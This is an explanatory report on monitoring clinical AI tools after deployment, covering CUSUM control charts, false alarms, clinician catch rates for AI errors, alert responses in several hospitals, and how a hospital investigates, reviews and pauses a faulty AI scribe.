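A control chart plots a measurement over time against a limit that it should rarely cross by chance. The hypothetical hospital expects one serious error in each monthly sample of 200 notes. The standard deviation of a rare-event count is about the square root of its average, so here it is also 1. A common limit is three standard deviations above the average, or 4 errors. If the error rate doubled, only about 5% of monthly samples would exceed that limit.

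The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, is better at detecting small, lasting changes because it adds up the evidence from successive months:

1. Take the month's number of errors and subtract the expected number (1).
2. Subtract an allowance, often half a standard deviation (0.5), so that small fluctuations do not build up.
3. Add the result to last month's total. If the new total is below zero, set it to zero.
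4. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a limit, such as four standard deviations (4).

Suppose the true error rate doubles in month 4:

| Month | Errors in 200 notes | Errors minus 1.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3 | +1.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 3 | +1.5 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 3 | +1.5 | 4.5 (alarm) |

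No single month exceeds 4 errors, but the running total passes the limit in month 8. With these settings, CUSUM takes about eight months on average to detect a doubling, and it raises a false alarm about once in 15 years. In those eight months the scribe would make about 800 extra serious errors. Either a lower limit or a larger sample would detect the change sooner, but a lower limit would also raise more false alarms. *Integrating Region-Specific SARS-CoV-2 Data for Statistical Wastewater Monitoring* (2025) applies the same formula to traces of the COVID-19 virus in sewage, with a limit of 4.5 standard deviations.

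False alarms are usually more frequent in practice, partly because nobody knows the normal level exactly. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness in clinical risk models, tested three limits in 48 simulated runs each. With a limit of four standard deviations, CUSUM detected the planted change in 41 runs but raised at least one false alarm in 11. With a limit of eight, it detected the change in 38 runs and raised false alarms in 3, but the median delay rose from zero to two monitoring periods.

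### Bern's chart of sex differences

Noori and colleagues used CUSUM to check whether the gap in accuracy between men and women was widening for BEACON, the intensive care risk score in Bern. Over the whole pilot, its AUROC for circulatory failure was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. The researchers divided the pilot into 18-day periods and calculated the gap in each.

Noori and colleagues calculated the baseline average and standard deviation of the gap from the first two periods. For each later period, they subtracted the baseline average and half a standard deviation from the gap, then added the result to the running total. The warning level was four standard deviations, or 0.225. In early February 2026 the gap reached 0.311, and the running total rose just above the warning level to 0.231 and then fell. They concluded that the spike probably reflected small patient numbers rather than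 a lasting change.

That explanation is plausible. The pilot included only 64 women, or about 11 admissions per period. The gap was the higher AUROC minus the lower one, so it could never be negative, and chance differences in either direction increased it. The baseline was also unreliable because it used a standard deviation calculated from two values, which has about a 38% chance of being less than half the true value. If that happened here, the warning level was far too low.

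The chart could also miss a real problem, because CUSUM only detects changes from the baseline. If BEACON had been less accurate for women from the first day, the baseline would have included that gap. A hospital therefore has to examine the overall figures of 0.81 and 0.87 as well as the trend.

### False alarms from repeated looks

The more often a hospital checks its data, the more likely it is to see a false alarm. Even if the scribe's error rate has not changed, a sample of 200 notes has an 8% chance of containing three or more serious errors. Over 12 monthly samples, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%. Monitoring several groups or measures at once has the same effect. If 20 independent charts each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will give one.

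The hospital can tolerate some false alarms if its first response is to read more notes, which is much less disruptive than pausing the scribe. It can also set alarm limits that account for repeated checks. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) develops a form of CUSUM whose limits change over time to keep the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period near a chosen level, such as 10%. In the paper's simulations, the chance of a false alarm exceeded that level when the initial set of trusted data was small.

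Another approach lets reviewers check results as often as they like and use them to choose the next cases. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tested it on software that extracts social information, such as a patient's housing, from clinical notes. The software agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The auditing method learned to concentrate on the weak categories, which helped it show sooner that performance was below the required level.

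### When treatment changes the outcome

Acting on a risk score can make a good model look wrong. Suppose the invented hospital's results for its sepsis score came from a silent trial, in which 40 of 135 alerts were right, a PPV of 30%. After launch, doctors respond to every alert with early treatment, which prevents sepsis in half of those 40 patients. Only 20 alerts then appear to be right, and a control chart would raise an alarm because effective treatment had lowered the PPV to 15%.

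Among patients without alerts, treatment can instead make the model look better. The score misses 10 patients who would develop sepsis. If doctors notice that 5 of them look ill and treat them in time to prevent it, the NPV rises from 98.8% to 99.4%, even though the score missed all 10.

Patients who did not get the extra treatment tend to be at lower risk, so measuring performance only in them does not show how well the system performs for everyone. Feng and colleagues' 2022 paper shows that a hospital can still use their data to answer a narrower question, such as whether untreated patients with a predicted risk of 20% develop the condition as often as they used to. This requires either that treatment does not depend on anything else that affects the outcome, once the analysis accounts for predicted risk and other recorded factors, or that any bias in who goes untreated stays constant over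 time. A hospital cannot fully verify either assumption.

Doctors' trust in a model can also delay detection of its deterioration. In one simulation, doctors treated almost everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the model deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, detection took much longer because few of them remained untreated. Trust made little difference when the change affected low-risk and high-risk patients equally.

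*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of monitoring a simulated model that predicts readmission to hospital. Ignoring the effect of treatment gave the fastest detection in some scenarios and some of the slowest in others. Checking whether predictions were overconfident in any patient group worked most consistently. Randomising patients to treatment sped up detection only in some scenarios, so it isn't always worth the ethical and practical difficulty.

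### The argument for formal tests

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should replace informal checks with hypothesis tests. It cites a review that found post-launch surveillance plans for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

One proposed method has three steps. The hospital first tests whether the patients' data, or the relationship between the data and the outcome, has changed since launch. If it has, the hospital tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance it set in advance, such as 5 percentage points of accuracy. If so, it looks for the groups of patients affected. The main benefit is that the hospital must decide, before seeing the results, how large a decline matters and how often it will accept a false alarm.

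Dolin and colleagues consider three alternatives. A model that keeps learning from new data can adapt quickly, but it needs a steady supply of known outcomes and has no fixed version to audit. Bayesian methods estimate the probability that something has changed, but they need starting assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify. Conformal prediction gives a range of possible answers instead of one. A widening range is a warning, but it may appear only after performance has dropped.

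The argument is convincing for risk scores, with two cautions. A test run on millions of records can detect a change too small to matter, so the tolerance is essential. A test can also easily miss a serious decline when there are few records. The hospital's three-error rule misses a doubling of the error rate in 68% of months, so a sample of 200 notes that raises no alarm is not evidence that the scribe is safe. Dolin and colleagues limit their proposal to predictive models. For a scribe, the known outcomes would have to come from the same reviewers whose time is scarce and who often disagree.

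### Eight months of appointments in New York

The missed-appointment model at Mount Sinai in New York does not need reviewers, because the scheduling system records who attended. Epic's developers trained the model on more than 7 million appointments from 2014 to 2017. When someone books an appointment, the model calculates the risk that the patient will miss it, and it recalculates the risk each night in the week before the appointment. Schedulers use the score to decide, for example, whom to call or which slots to double-book.

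Noori and colleagues compared the last prediction before each appointment with what happened, using the 2.9 million records from May to December 2025. The AUROC was only 0.646, and calibration varied widely:

| Appointments | Predicted share missed, compared with actual |
|---|---|
| Morning, afternoon and night | 5.4 to 13.0 percentage points too high |
| Evening (5 to 10 pm) | 26.8 points too low (31.7% predicted, 58.5% actual) |
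| Unchanged after booking | 3.2 points too high |
| Changed after booking | 9.6 points too high |

Calibration can also worsen over time while the AUROC holds steady, so a hospital should track both. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a nine-year study in which this happened to seven models for acute kidney injury.

The evening error affected 2,122 records, or 0.07% of the total. Almost half of random samples of 1,000 records would have contained no evening appointments, and reviewers would have needed a sample of about 40,000 to get 29 evening appointments. The analysts found the error because they had every record and broke the results down by time of day. If analysts check enough groups, some will look bad by chance, but with 2,122 records, chance could account for only about 2 of the 26.8 percentage points.

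The model also did worse during severe weather. If a chart raises an alarm in a stormy week, staff should check whether the weather explains the decline before concluding that it will last.

Calls to patients could have distorted the results in the same way as early treatment for sepsis. If schedulers call the patients with the highest scores and persuade them to come, the model will seem to have overestimated their risk. Patients who got a call missed appointments at a rate 4.3 percentage points lower. But the model's predictions were also about 10 points too high for patients who got no call, so the calls cannot explain most of the error.

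## Measuring what clinicians do with AI outputs

In the invented hospital, Dr Lind signed the amlodipine note 42 seconds after opening it and changed nothing. The log records that signature as a completed safety control, but the hospital also needs to know the catch rate, meaning the share of serious errors in drafts that doctors correct before signing. Control coverage would be 100% whether doctors caught 90 of the month's 100 serious errors, letting 10 reach patients' charts, or caught only 30, letting 70 through.

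### Experiments on missed errors

The most relevant experiments plant errors in AI drafts and count how many readers miss. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) quotes Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors research centre at the American health system MedStar. He said that 75% of physicians missed the error in simulations where they answered patients' messages with the help of a flawed AI draft. Fox and colleagues cite a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors. Both figures may come from the same research, so they should not count as two independent results. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, unlike AI judges, which are much worse at catching omissions. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, even clinicians who could read the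 source document alongside the text found only 50.4% of omissions.

Wrong advice can also make clinicians less accurate than they would be alone. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

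| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI product was fictional, and 30% is a very high error rate for a clinical tool, so these figures may not carry over to practice. The direction of any difference is unclear, because readers might trust a tool more if it were rarely wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals with a similar result, in which incorrect AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy below the level without AI.

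Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer, is older than language models. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of software that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Fluent, confident text might make the bias worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

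Other results are more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians worked from the same AI drafts, one of which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians deleted these false details, but the least experienced did not. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) found that physicians who oversaw an AI system's consultations with patient actors consistently corrected its invented details.

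The type of error may explain much of the difference, because a garbled word or an invented splint is easier to notice than a plausible wrong dose. Published catch rates range from about a quarter of errors to nearly all of them, so a hospital cannot assume that its own doctors are at the upper end.

### Signals in the record

| Signal | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Time from opening to signing | That the doctor had too little time to read the draft | Whether the doctor was reading during a longer time |
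| Edits | What the doctor changed | Whether the change fixed an error, or which errors remain |
| Overrides | That the clinician disagreed with the output | Who was right |
| Ignored alerts | That nobody responded in the software | Whether someone had already acted |
| Ratings and comments | A problem worth investigating | How common the problem is |
| Later corrections | An error that got past the sign-off | Errors that nobody has found |

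Reading time is most useful when it is very short. If the amlodipine draft had 400 words, reading it at 250 words a minute would take 96 seconds, so Dr Lind cannot have read all of it in 42 seconds. A doctor who left a draft open for five minutes might have read it carefully, answered the phone or kept it open to look thorough.

Edits are harder to interpret. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians corrected names, doses and test details, but also turned paragraphs into lists, moved text between sections and cut repetition. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, from scratch or with AI drafts. Much of the ophthalmologists' editing adapted generic answers to local practice and what patients expected.

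*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that studies of AI-drafted replies commonly use edit distance, which measures how much text the clinician changed. Correcting "Continue tacrolimus" to "Stop tacrolimus" might save the patient from serious harm, but it counts as a much smaller edit than reformatting a long paragraph. A hospital would learn more by counting edits to drugs, doses, allergies and diagnoses separately from other edits.

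Another signal is whether a clinician uses a draft at all. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used software to count errors in 1,570 drafted replies. The 132 drafts that clinicians used had 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 in those they discarded, so clinicians seem to have picked the better ones. A few subtle errors were slightly more common in the drafts they used. For example, the rate of failing to tell a patient to seek more urgent care was 1.1 percentage points higher. That difference amounts to only one or two of the 132 messages, so it is weak evidence that clinicians overlook such errors.

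### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Suppose doctors at the invented hospital correct serious errors in 30 notes a month. The number of corrections depends on two unknowns:

corrections = serious errors in drafts × catch rate

If doctors caught 30 serious errors, the scribe could have made 30, 100 or 300, which means the doctors could have caught 100%, 30% or 10% of them. A falling override rate is also ambiguous, because the scribe may be improving or the doctors may have stopped checking its output.

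Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The comparison does not show whether the clinicians missed errors or the software counted things that did not matter.

Later chart review can separate the two explanations. Each month, the invented hospital's reviewers check the 249 most suspicious drafts and find about 50 serious errors. They can then check whether each error remains in the signed note. If doctors had corrected 15 of the 50, the catch rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 44%. That would be precise enough to show that sign-off does not reliably catch serious errors. The 30% may still be too optimistic, because errors that the checker can find may also be the ones that doctors notice most easily.

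A hospital can directly measure how often clinicians catch AI errors by planting some, since it knows how many it planted. For messages or X-rays, staff can mix invented cases into the normal queue. This doesn't work for visit notes, because the doctor was at the visit and would recognise a fictitious patient. Instead, the hospital could stage visits with actors, or have software insert an error into a real draft and remove it when the doctor signs. The second method is more realistic, but if the removal fails, the hospital has put a false statement into a real patient's chart, so staged visits are the safer place to start.

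A planted test can also overstate everyday vigilance. If 0.5% of drafts contain serious errors, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day receives one such draft about every ten working days. A doctor who knows that a test is under way, or who sees several errors in a morning, will probably read more carefully than usual. One or two planted errors per doctor are too few to judge individual doctors, so the hospital should use the pooled result to judge the control.

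### Ignored alerts in Ho Chi Minh City

Clinicians choose whether to respond to an alert. At the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City, Noori and colleagues logged a model that uses pulse signals from a wearable sensor to predict worsening tetanus. The pilot covered 15 patients and produced 3,406 records, and clinicians annotated 1,105 of them. In the log, an alert counted as "handled" if it prompted any interaction with the software and as "ignored" if it didn't.

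Clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts about the sickest patients, those with grade 4 tetanus, which disrupts control of the heart and circulation. Noori and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the clinicians were tired of alerts, did not know how to interpret them, or already knew that the patient was deteriorating. The annotations give some support to the third reason, because clinicians also judged more of the alerts to reflect real disease as patients got sicker, and a correct alert may add nothing to what a clinician already knows. However, some alerts in grade 4 patients led clinicians to notice a recovery or a hospital-acquired infection that they had not recognised.

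Later events can help to judge whether clinicians were right to dismiss an alert. For one patient, clinicians confirmed eight alerts as signs of severe disease, but dismissed or doubted five others that came within six hours before the patient reached grade 4. The average heart rate in those five alerts was 137 beats per minute, closer to the 142 in the confirmed alerts than to the 126 in the false alarms.

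The study is very small, with only 15 patients, one of them a woman. Each patient contributed an average of 227 records, so a few patients could account for the whole pattern. Alerts from the same patient are not independent, so the 3,406 records carry much less information than the same number of independent records would. Clinicians may also act at the bedside without touching the software, so an ignored alert does not mean that anyone neglected a patient. The actions staff take after an alert can be a better signal than their clicks. One example is the extra lactate tests after alarms in Bern, although those tests might have happened anyway.

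### Unresolved warnings at Penda Health

The largest body of evidence on how clinicians respond to a language model's warnings comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, reads the record during a visit and returns a green, yellow or red response. A red response opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge but can then continue past without changing anything.

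*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits and compares clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last response in any category was red. The tool ran silently for clinicians without access, which showed how often visits would end in red if nobody saw the warnings.

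At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the warnings made little difference. Penda's staff reviewed the red warnings and found them generally good. They then watched clinicians work and found that the tool was often too slow. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda sped up the software, coached clinicians and showed them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The rate then fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it. Clinicians with the tool also made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to independent physicians who did not know which group each visit came from.

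The final colour was an imperfect guide to treatment errors. Physicians found significant errors in 68.1% of visits where the last treatment response was red and 33.6% where it was green. The physicians often disagreed with each other about treatment errors, with a kappa of only 0.223. The measure also relies on the tool's own ratings, so a clinician might turn a warning green by rewording the record without changing the patient's care.

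*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a later randomised trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, mid-level practitioners with a three-year diploma. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the AI tool and 2.0% of those in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that the tool helped patients get better. The tool did improve the quality of the clinicians' notes. Njeri, a clinician, told WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that she would have missed an infant's heart defect without it. Such cases can be too rare to affect the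 trial's result, even when they matter greatly to a family.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red warnings and what clinicians did about them:

| Clinician's response to the advice | Warnings |
|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 (19.5%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 (57.3%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 (23.2%) |

The experts considered the advice definitely or mostly appropriate in 91.8% of cases and somewhat or clearly unsafe in 4.2%. They judged only 28.4% of the clinicians' decisions to be justified. The other 716 decisions were unjustified, far more than the 232 cases in which clinicians did not follow the advice. At least 289 of the unjustified decisions must therefore have involved partly followed advice, and a hospital that counted only outright rejections would have missed them. Full compliance is also a bad target, because it would have meant following the 42 pieces of unsafe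 advice.

The 23.2% is a share of sampled warnings, whereas the earlier 20% is a share of visits. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it cannot show whether the earlier coaching would have led to better outcomes.

### Ratings and complaints

Complaints are a weak way to detect errors, because a user has to notice an error before reporting it. In *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) studied 6,233 medical chatbots that people had built and published in OpenAI's store. About 91% had no ratings. Of the 573 with ratings, 571 averaged three stars or more.

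Researchers gave each of 1,500 chatbots an exam-style clinical scenario five times and scored the answers for hallucination. Among the 1,000 most used chatbots, these scores had almost no correlation with user reviews (−0.04 to 0.07) or with the number of conversations, so popular and well-reviewed chatbots were no more accurate than the rest by this measure.

The study looked at members of the public, and clinicians are better able to recognise a wrong answer. A single scenario is also a rough test of a chatbot, and rough tests and ratings that hardly vary both push correlations towards zero. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat high ratings or a lack of complaints as evidence of accuracy.

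Clinicians' feedback is also incomplete. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot meant to evaluate notes for safety, in which 31 physicians rated only 356 of 7,545 notes. Comments can still reveal new kinds of problems, as they did for Hyperscribe.

### Who should be responsible for checking

One view is that the licensed clinician must check every output. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* argues that a clinician should review and edit each AI-drafted message to a patient before release. One good reason for such a rule is that the doctor was at the visit and may remember what the patient said even if the recording is unclear. Another is that it makes a named person answerable for what the chart says, which discourages hospitals and vendors from blaming the software.

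Others argue that no one can reliably review AI outputs at high volume. Noori and colleagues cite the US Food and Drug Administration's position that clinicians cannot feasibly oversee every output of generative AI. Ratwani argues that people are generally poor at tasks that require constant vigilance, so human review is not always a suitable safeguard. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) adds that clinicians are legally responsible for the accuracy of notes while vendors control the design and updates. Shannon, whose company sells monitoring, similarly complains in DiMe's profile that clinicians carry the liability without any independent record of what the AI did.

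Careful checking also uses up the time AI is supposed to save. In simulations cited in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that pace, the invented hospital's 20,000 notes would take 1,500 hours a month, compared with 233 hours at Dr Lind's 42 seconds per note. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) calls this an "accountability paradox". The three physicians in that study rated AI drafts about as good as their own reports and changed about 8% of the content, but reported no significant time savings because they still had to verify everything.

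The two views can be reconciled, because one concerns who is responsible for a note and the other concerns whether reading it catches errors. A doctor can be fully responsible for a note and still miss most of the errors in it. The hospital should keep the doctor's sign-off, but should not rely on it to catch errors without measuring how many it catches.

An independent check makes a large difference even if doctors are poor at finding errors. Suppose they catch 30%. With no other check, 70 of the month's 100 serious errors stay in patients' charts. If the automated checker flags 80 and reviewers correct them all, doctors catch 6 of the other 20, and 14 remain. Doctors may also read less carefully once they know about the checker. If their catch rate fell to 10%, 18 errors would remain, still far fewer than 70. But if the checker then stopped working without anyone noticing, 90 would remain,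 more than before the hospital installed it.

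## Responding when an interaction goes wrong

When Jennifer Shannon's AI scribe made up an order for a mood stabiliser, she happened to catch the error. DiMe's profile of her warns that another clinician could have acted on the note, but does not describe how she or her clinic followed it up. Suppose the same thing happens in the invented hospital, and a psychiatrist notices a week after a visit that the signed note includes an order she never made for lithium, a mood stabiliser that is toxic at doses only slightly above normal.

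### From discovery to closure

Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose a way to review such cases, modelled on the conferences where surgeons discuss operations that went badly. The review assigns no blame. It runs from detection through a standard intake form, preservation of evidence and a review by several professions to a corrective action with an owner and a deadline. With the clinical and technical work added, the invented hospital has eight steps:

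1. Protect the patient and correct the record. The psychiatrist calls the patient and checks whether anyone ordered or dispensed lithium. The false statement may also have reached the medication list, a referral letter or the patient's online copy of the note. She corrects each with a dated amendment and leaves the original readable, because it is evidence.
2. Preserve the interaction record. Staff suspend automatic deletion for this visit the same day and ask the vendor to do so too. They save the audio, transcript, draft, versions and logs, and a picture of what the doctor's screen looked like.
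3. Reconstruct what happened. If the psychiatrist said "we could consider lithium", the scribe turned an option into an order. If the transcript mentions lithium but the audio does not, the speech recognition failed. If neither mentions it, the scribe invented it. The control status shows whether the dose check ran and what it returned.
4. Decide whether the cause is local or general. Staff run the same transcript through the same version ten times. Several false orders would point to a general fault. Ten clean drafts would prove little, because a fault that occurs in 1% of runs has only a 10% chance of appearing in ten.
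5. Search for similar interactions. Software can list every note that records a new prescription with no matching order.
6. Restrict or stop the system if the search finds more cases. A serious general fault can justify this on the first day, before the other steps are complete.
7. Notify the affected patients, the clinicians who may have read the notes, the scribe's other users and the vendor, and any regulator that requires a report.
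8. Confirm the repair. If half the test runs produced the false order before the repair, ten clean runs afterwards are good evidence. If the fault occurred once in 1,000 notes, it takes about 3,000 clean notes, or just over three days of normal use.

How much of this the hospital can do depends on which records it kept. In the table, "neither" describes cases such as a doctor getting an answer from a consumer chatbot on their phone, where no hospital system has a record of the interaction.

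| Step | Full interaction record | Only the final note | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the patient | Staff can trace the false order from the draft to each copy | Staff can see the chart and compare it with the orders | Staff rely on what people remember |
| Preserve evidence | Audio, transcript, draft, versions, control status | The note and its signature | Written statements from those involved |
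| Reconstruct | Which stage failed, and whether the dose check ran | The note is wrong, but the AI or the doctor could have written the error | No answer |
| Local or general | Whether errors follow a version, clinic or type of visit | Whether other notes contain the same error | No answer |
| Find similar cases | A search limited to the faulty version | A search of all notes, including those that doctors typed | Staff wait for more reports |
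| Restrict or stop | One version or feature | The whole scribe | A general ban, which is hard to enforce |
| Notify | Each affected patient | Patients whose notes look wrong | The patient in the original report |
| Confirm the repair | Replay the transcript and watch new notes | Watch new notes | No answer |

The middle column may be optimistic, since the Department of Veterans Affairs could not tell which of its notes AI had written. Mui and colleagues argue that a hospital should review a case even when the logs are missing, and treat the missing logs as a fault that needs its own corrective action. This is sensible, because otherwise the worst-documented tools would get the fewest reviews.

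They also ask reviewers to classify each case by its trigger, its mechanism, its effect on care and the corrective action. In one of their examples, a patient's methotrexate bottle is labelled for daily use. People take this drug weekly for rheumatoid arthritis, and daily doses can kill. The AI tool accepts the label and recommends a refill. The trigger is the wrong label and incomplete records, and the mechanism is the tool's failure to detect the danger. The effect on care is an unsafe recommendation, and the corrective actions include an automatic check on how often the patient takes methotrexate. For the lithium note, a similar corrective action would be software that compares each prescription in a draft with the orders from that visit.

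Two clinicians classified five such cases and agreed on all 20 judgements. But the team produced these illustrative cases by prompting language models, and each came with a clear account of what had gone wrong. Real cases with missing logs will probably produce more disagreement, and nobody has yet tested the method in a working hospital.

### Looking back at 800 notes

When a fault affects many interactions, the hospital has to review all of them. In the invented hospital, 800 notes from the Riverside clinic had bypassed the dose check. At the usual rate of 0.5%, 4 of them would contain serious errors, though the number could easily range from 1 to 8 by chance.

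The quickest first step is to run the dose check on the 800 stored drafts. But the check catches only 30 of every 100 serious errors, because most don't involve a drug or dose and it misses some that do. It would therefore flag about one of the 4 serious errors, and a working dose check would have missed the other three too.

That might suggest that the failure did little damage and that checking the flagged drafts is enough. The hospital should still read all 800 notes, because the true number of errors could be much higher than 4:

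- The 0.5% comes mostly from version 4.2 of the scribe, while Riverside was using version 4.3. An update that stopped calling the dose check may have broken other things. If version 4.3 makes serious errors in 2% of notes, there are 16.
- Riverside may have different patients. If a quarter of its visits involved an interpreter, the rates in the invented hospital would give about 22 serious errors.
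- The 0.5% is an estimate from samples, and reviewers miss some errors.

Riverside's doctors may also have read their drafts less carefully because they assumed the dose check had run. This would have let more errors reach patients' charts without changing the number of errors in the drafts.

At ten minutes a note, the review takes 133 hours, four times the hospital's usual monthly review. Reviewers start with the drafts that the dose check now flags, then read notes with a new or changed drug, since those patients may currently be taking the wrong medication. They compare each note with its transcript, which the hospital keeps for 180 days. Without transcripts, they could find contradictions within a note but not plausible fabrications. Without control status, the hospital would not know which notes had bypassed the check and would have to review all 20,000 from that month, which would take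 over 3,300 hours.

The hospital should tell every patient whose chart contained a serious error, even if it caused no harm. It probably doesn't need to write to the hundreds whose notes turn out to be sound, but it should answer honestly if they ask.

A look-back sometimes has to include cases from before the fault appeared. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) describes an update to software that measures lung nodules, small spots on a CT scan that can be early cancer. An internal audit ran both versions on the same scans. The two versions gave different nodule counts in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the difference in measured size was large enough to change the follow-up plan. These differences do not show which version was wrong, so patients scanned before the update may also need a second look.

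### When to pause a system, and who decides

A hospital should set its triggers for pausing a system before launch, when nobody is under pressure to defend the tool. Some events justify a pause by themselves, such as a death that the tool may have caused, or a required control that has stopped running at a whole site. Changes in a rate usually need investigation first. In an example from the Royal College of Radiologists, disagreement between an AI tool and radiologists over collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% across two audits. The department reviews the affected cases and monitors the tool more closely until it understands the cause. This response is proportionate because a rise of that size could be chance with 100 cases in each audit. If each audit had 1,000 cases, the rise would almost certainly not be chance, and suspending the tool would be easier to justify.

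*AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), recommends that each tool have a plan for pausing it, a substitute workflow, and a named person accountable for the final safety decision. It also recommends that the team overseeing a tool be separate, where possible, from the team that deployed it. Mui and colleagues similarly want the reviewers to be independent of AI development and vendor relationships.

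In the hypothetical hospital, the chief medical information officer and a deputy can switch off the scribe. The hospital might also let the IT manager on duty pause it for up to 24 hours, since faults can appear at night or on weekends. Restarting the scribe should require more evidence than pausing it, and the person who approves the restart should not be the one who championed the purchase.

Stopping a useful system can also harm patients. The invented hospital's sepsis score flags 40 of every 50 inpatients who later develop sepsis. Without it, nurses would probably miss some of those 40 and notice the rest later. If stopping the scribe added five minutes to each note, the hospital would lose about 76 hours of doctors' time a day. Doctors also make errors in their own notes, so pausing the scribe prevents harm only if it is worse than what replaces it.

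Restricting a tool's use is often better than removing it. The Royal College of Radiologists gives the illustrative case of a child with bleeding in the brain whose scan waited several hours for a radiologist. The hospital's AI tool moved urgent head scans up the list, but it was not designed for children. The radiographer had seen the abnormality but said nothing, assuming the tool would flag it. In response, the department kept the tool for adults and began putting every child's head scan at the top of the list. Removing the tool would have made adults with bleeding wait longer, and would not by itself have put the next child's scan first.

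The invented hospital can likewise return Riverside to version 4.2, or turn off the part of the scribe that drafts prescriptions while it investigates the lithium note. Sometimes a tool needs adjusting because other equipment has changed. The Royal College of Radiologists also describes a breast-screening tool that began to flag nearly half of all mammograms, three times as many as before, after the mammography system's software was upgraded. Setting a new threshold for images from the upgraded system solved the problem.

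### Why safety reporting misses AI events

Most hospitals already have a system for staff to report errors and near misses. It depends on someone noticing a problem and describing it usefully, and AI makes both harder. Joyce and colleagues point out that patients and families are often the first to notice harm, but they rarely see the AI tools that affect their care. The daughter who found amlodipine in her mother's note could report that the drug was wrong, but not that the error came from an AI scribe.

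Staff have a similar problem. MedStar Health lets people indicate in a safety report that AI may have played a part. At an event covered by Healthcare Innovation, MedStar's Raj Ratwani called this "a weak solution", because staff may blame something else. Many forms have no field for AI, so ten reports about the same AI scribe could be filed under ten different categories. Missing the pattern matters more with AI errors than with most human ones, because software can repeat an error across many patients before anyone notices.

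Joyce and colleagues propose adding an AI flag to the existing safety-event reporting form instead of building a separate system. At Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, a clinical reviewer with AI expertise works with the people responsible for the tool to find the root cause of each flagged event. Staff can report other concerns, such as a confusing screen, through a separate channel. Dashboards track the number and severity of problems for each tool and location. Co-author Nicoleta Economou runs Duke's AI governance programme. The paper does not report how many events the flag has found.

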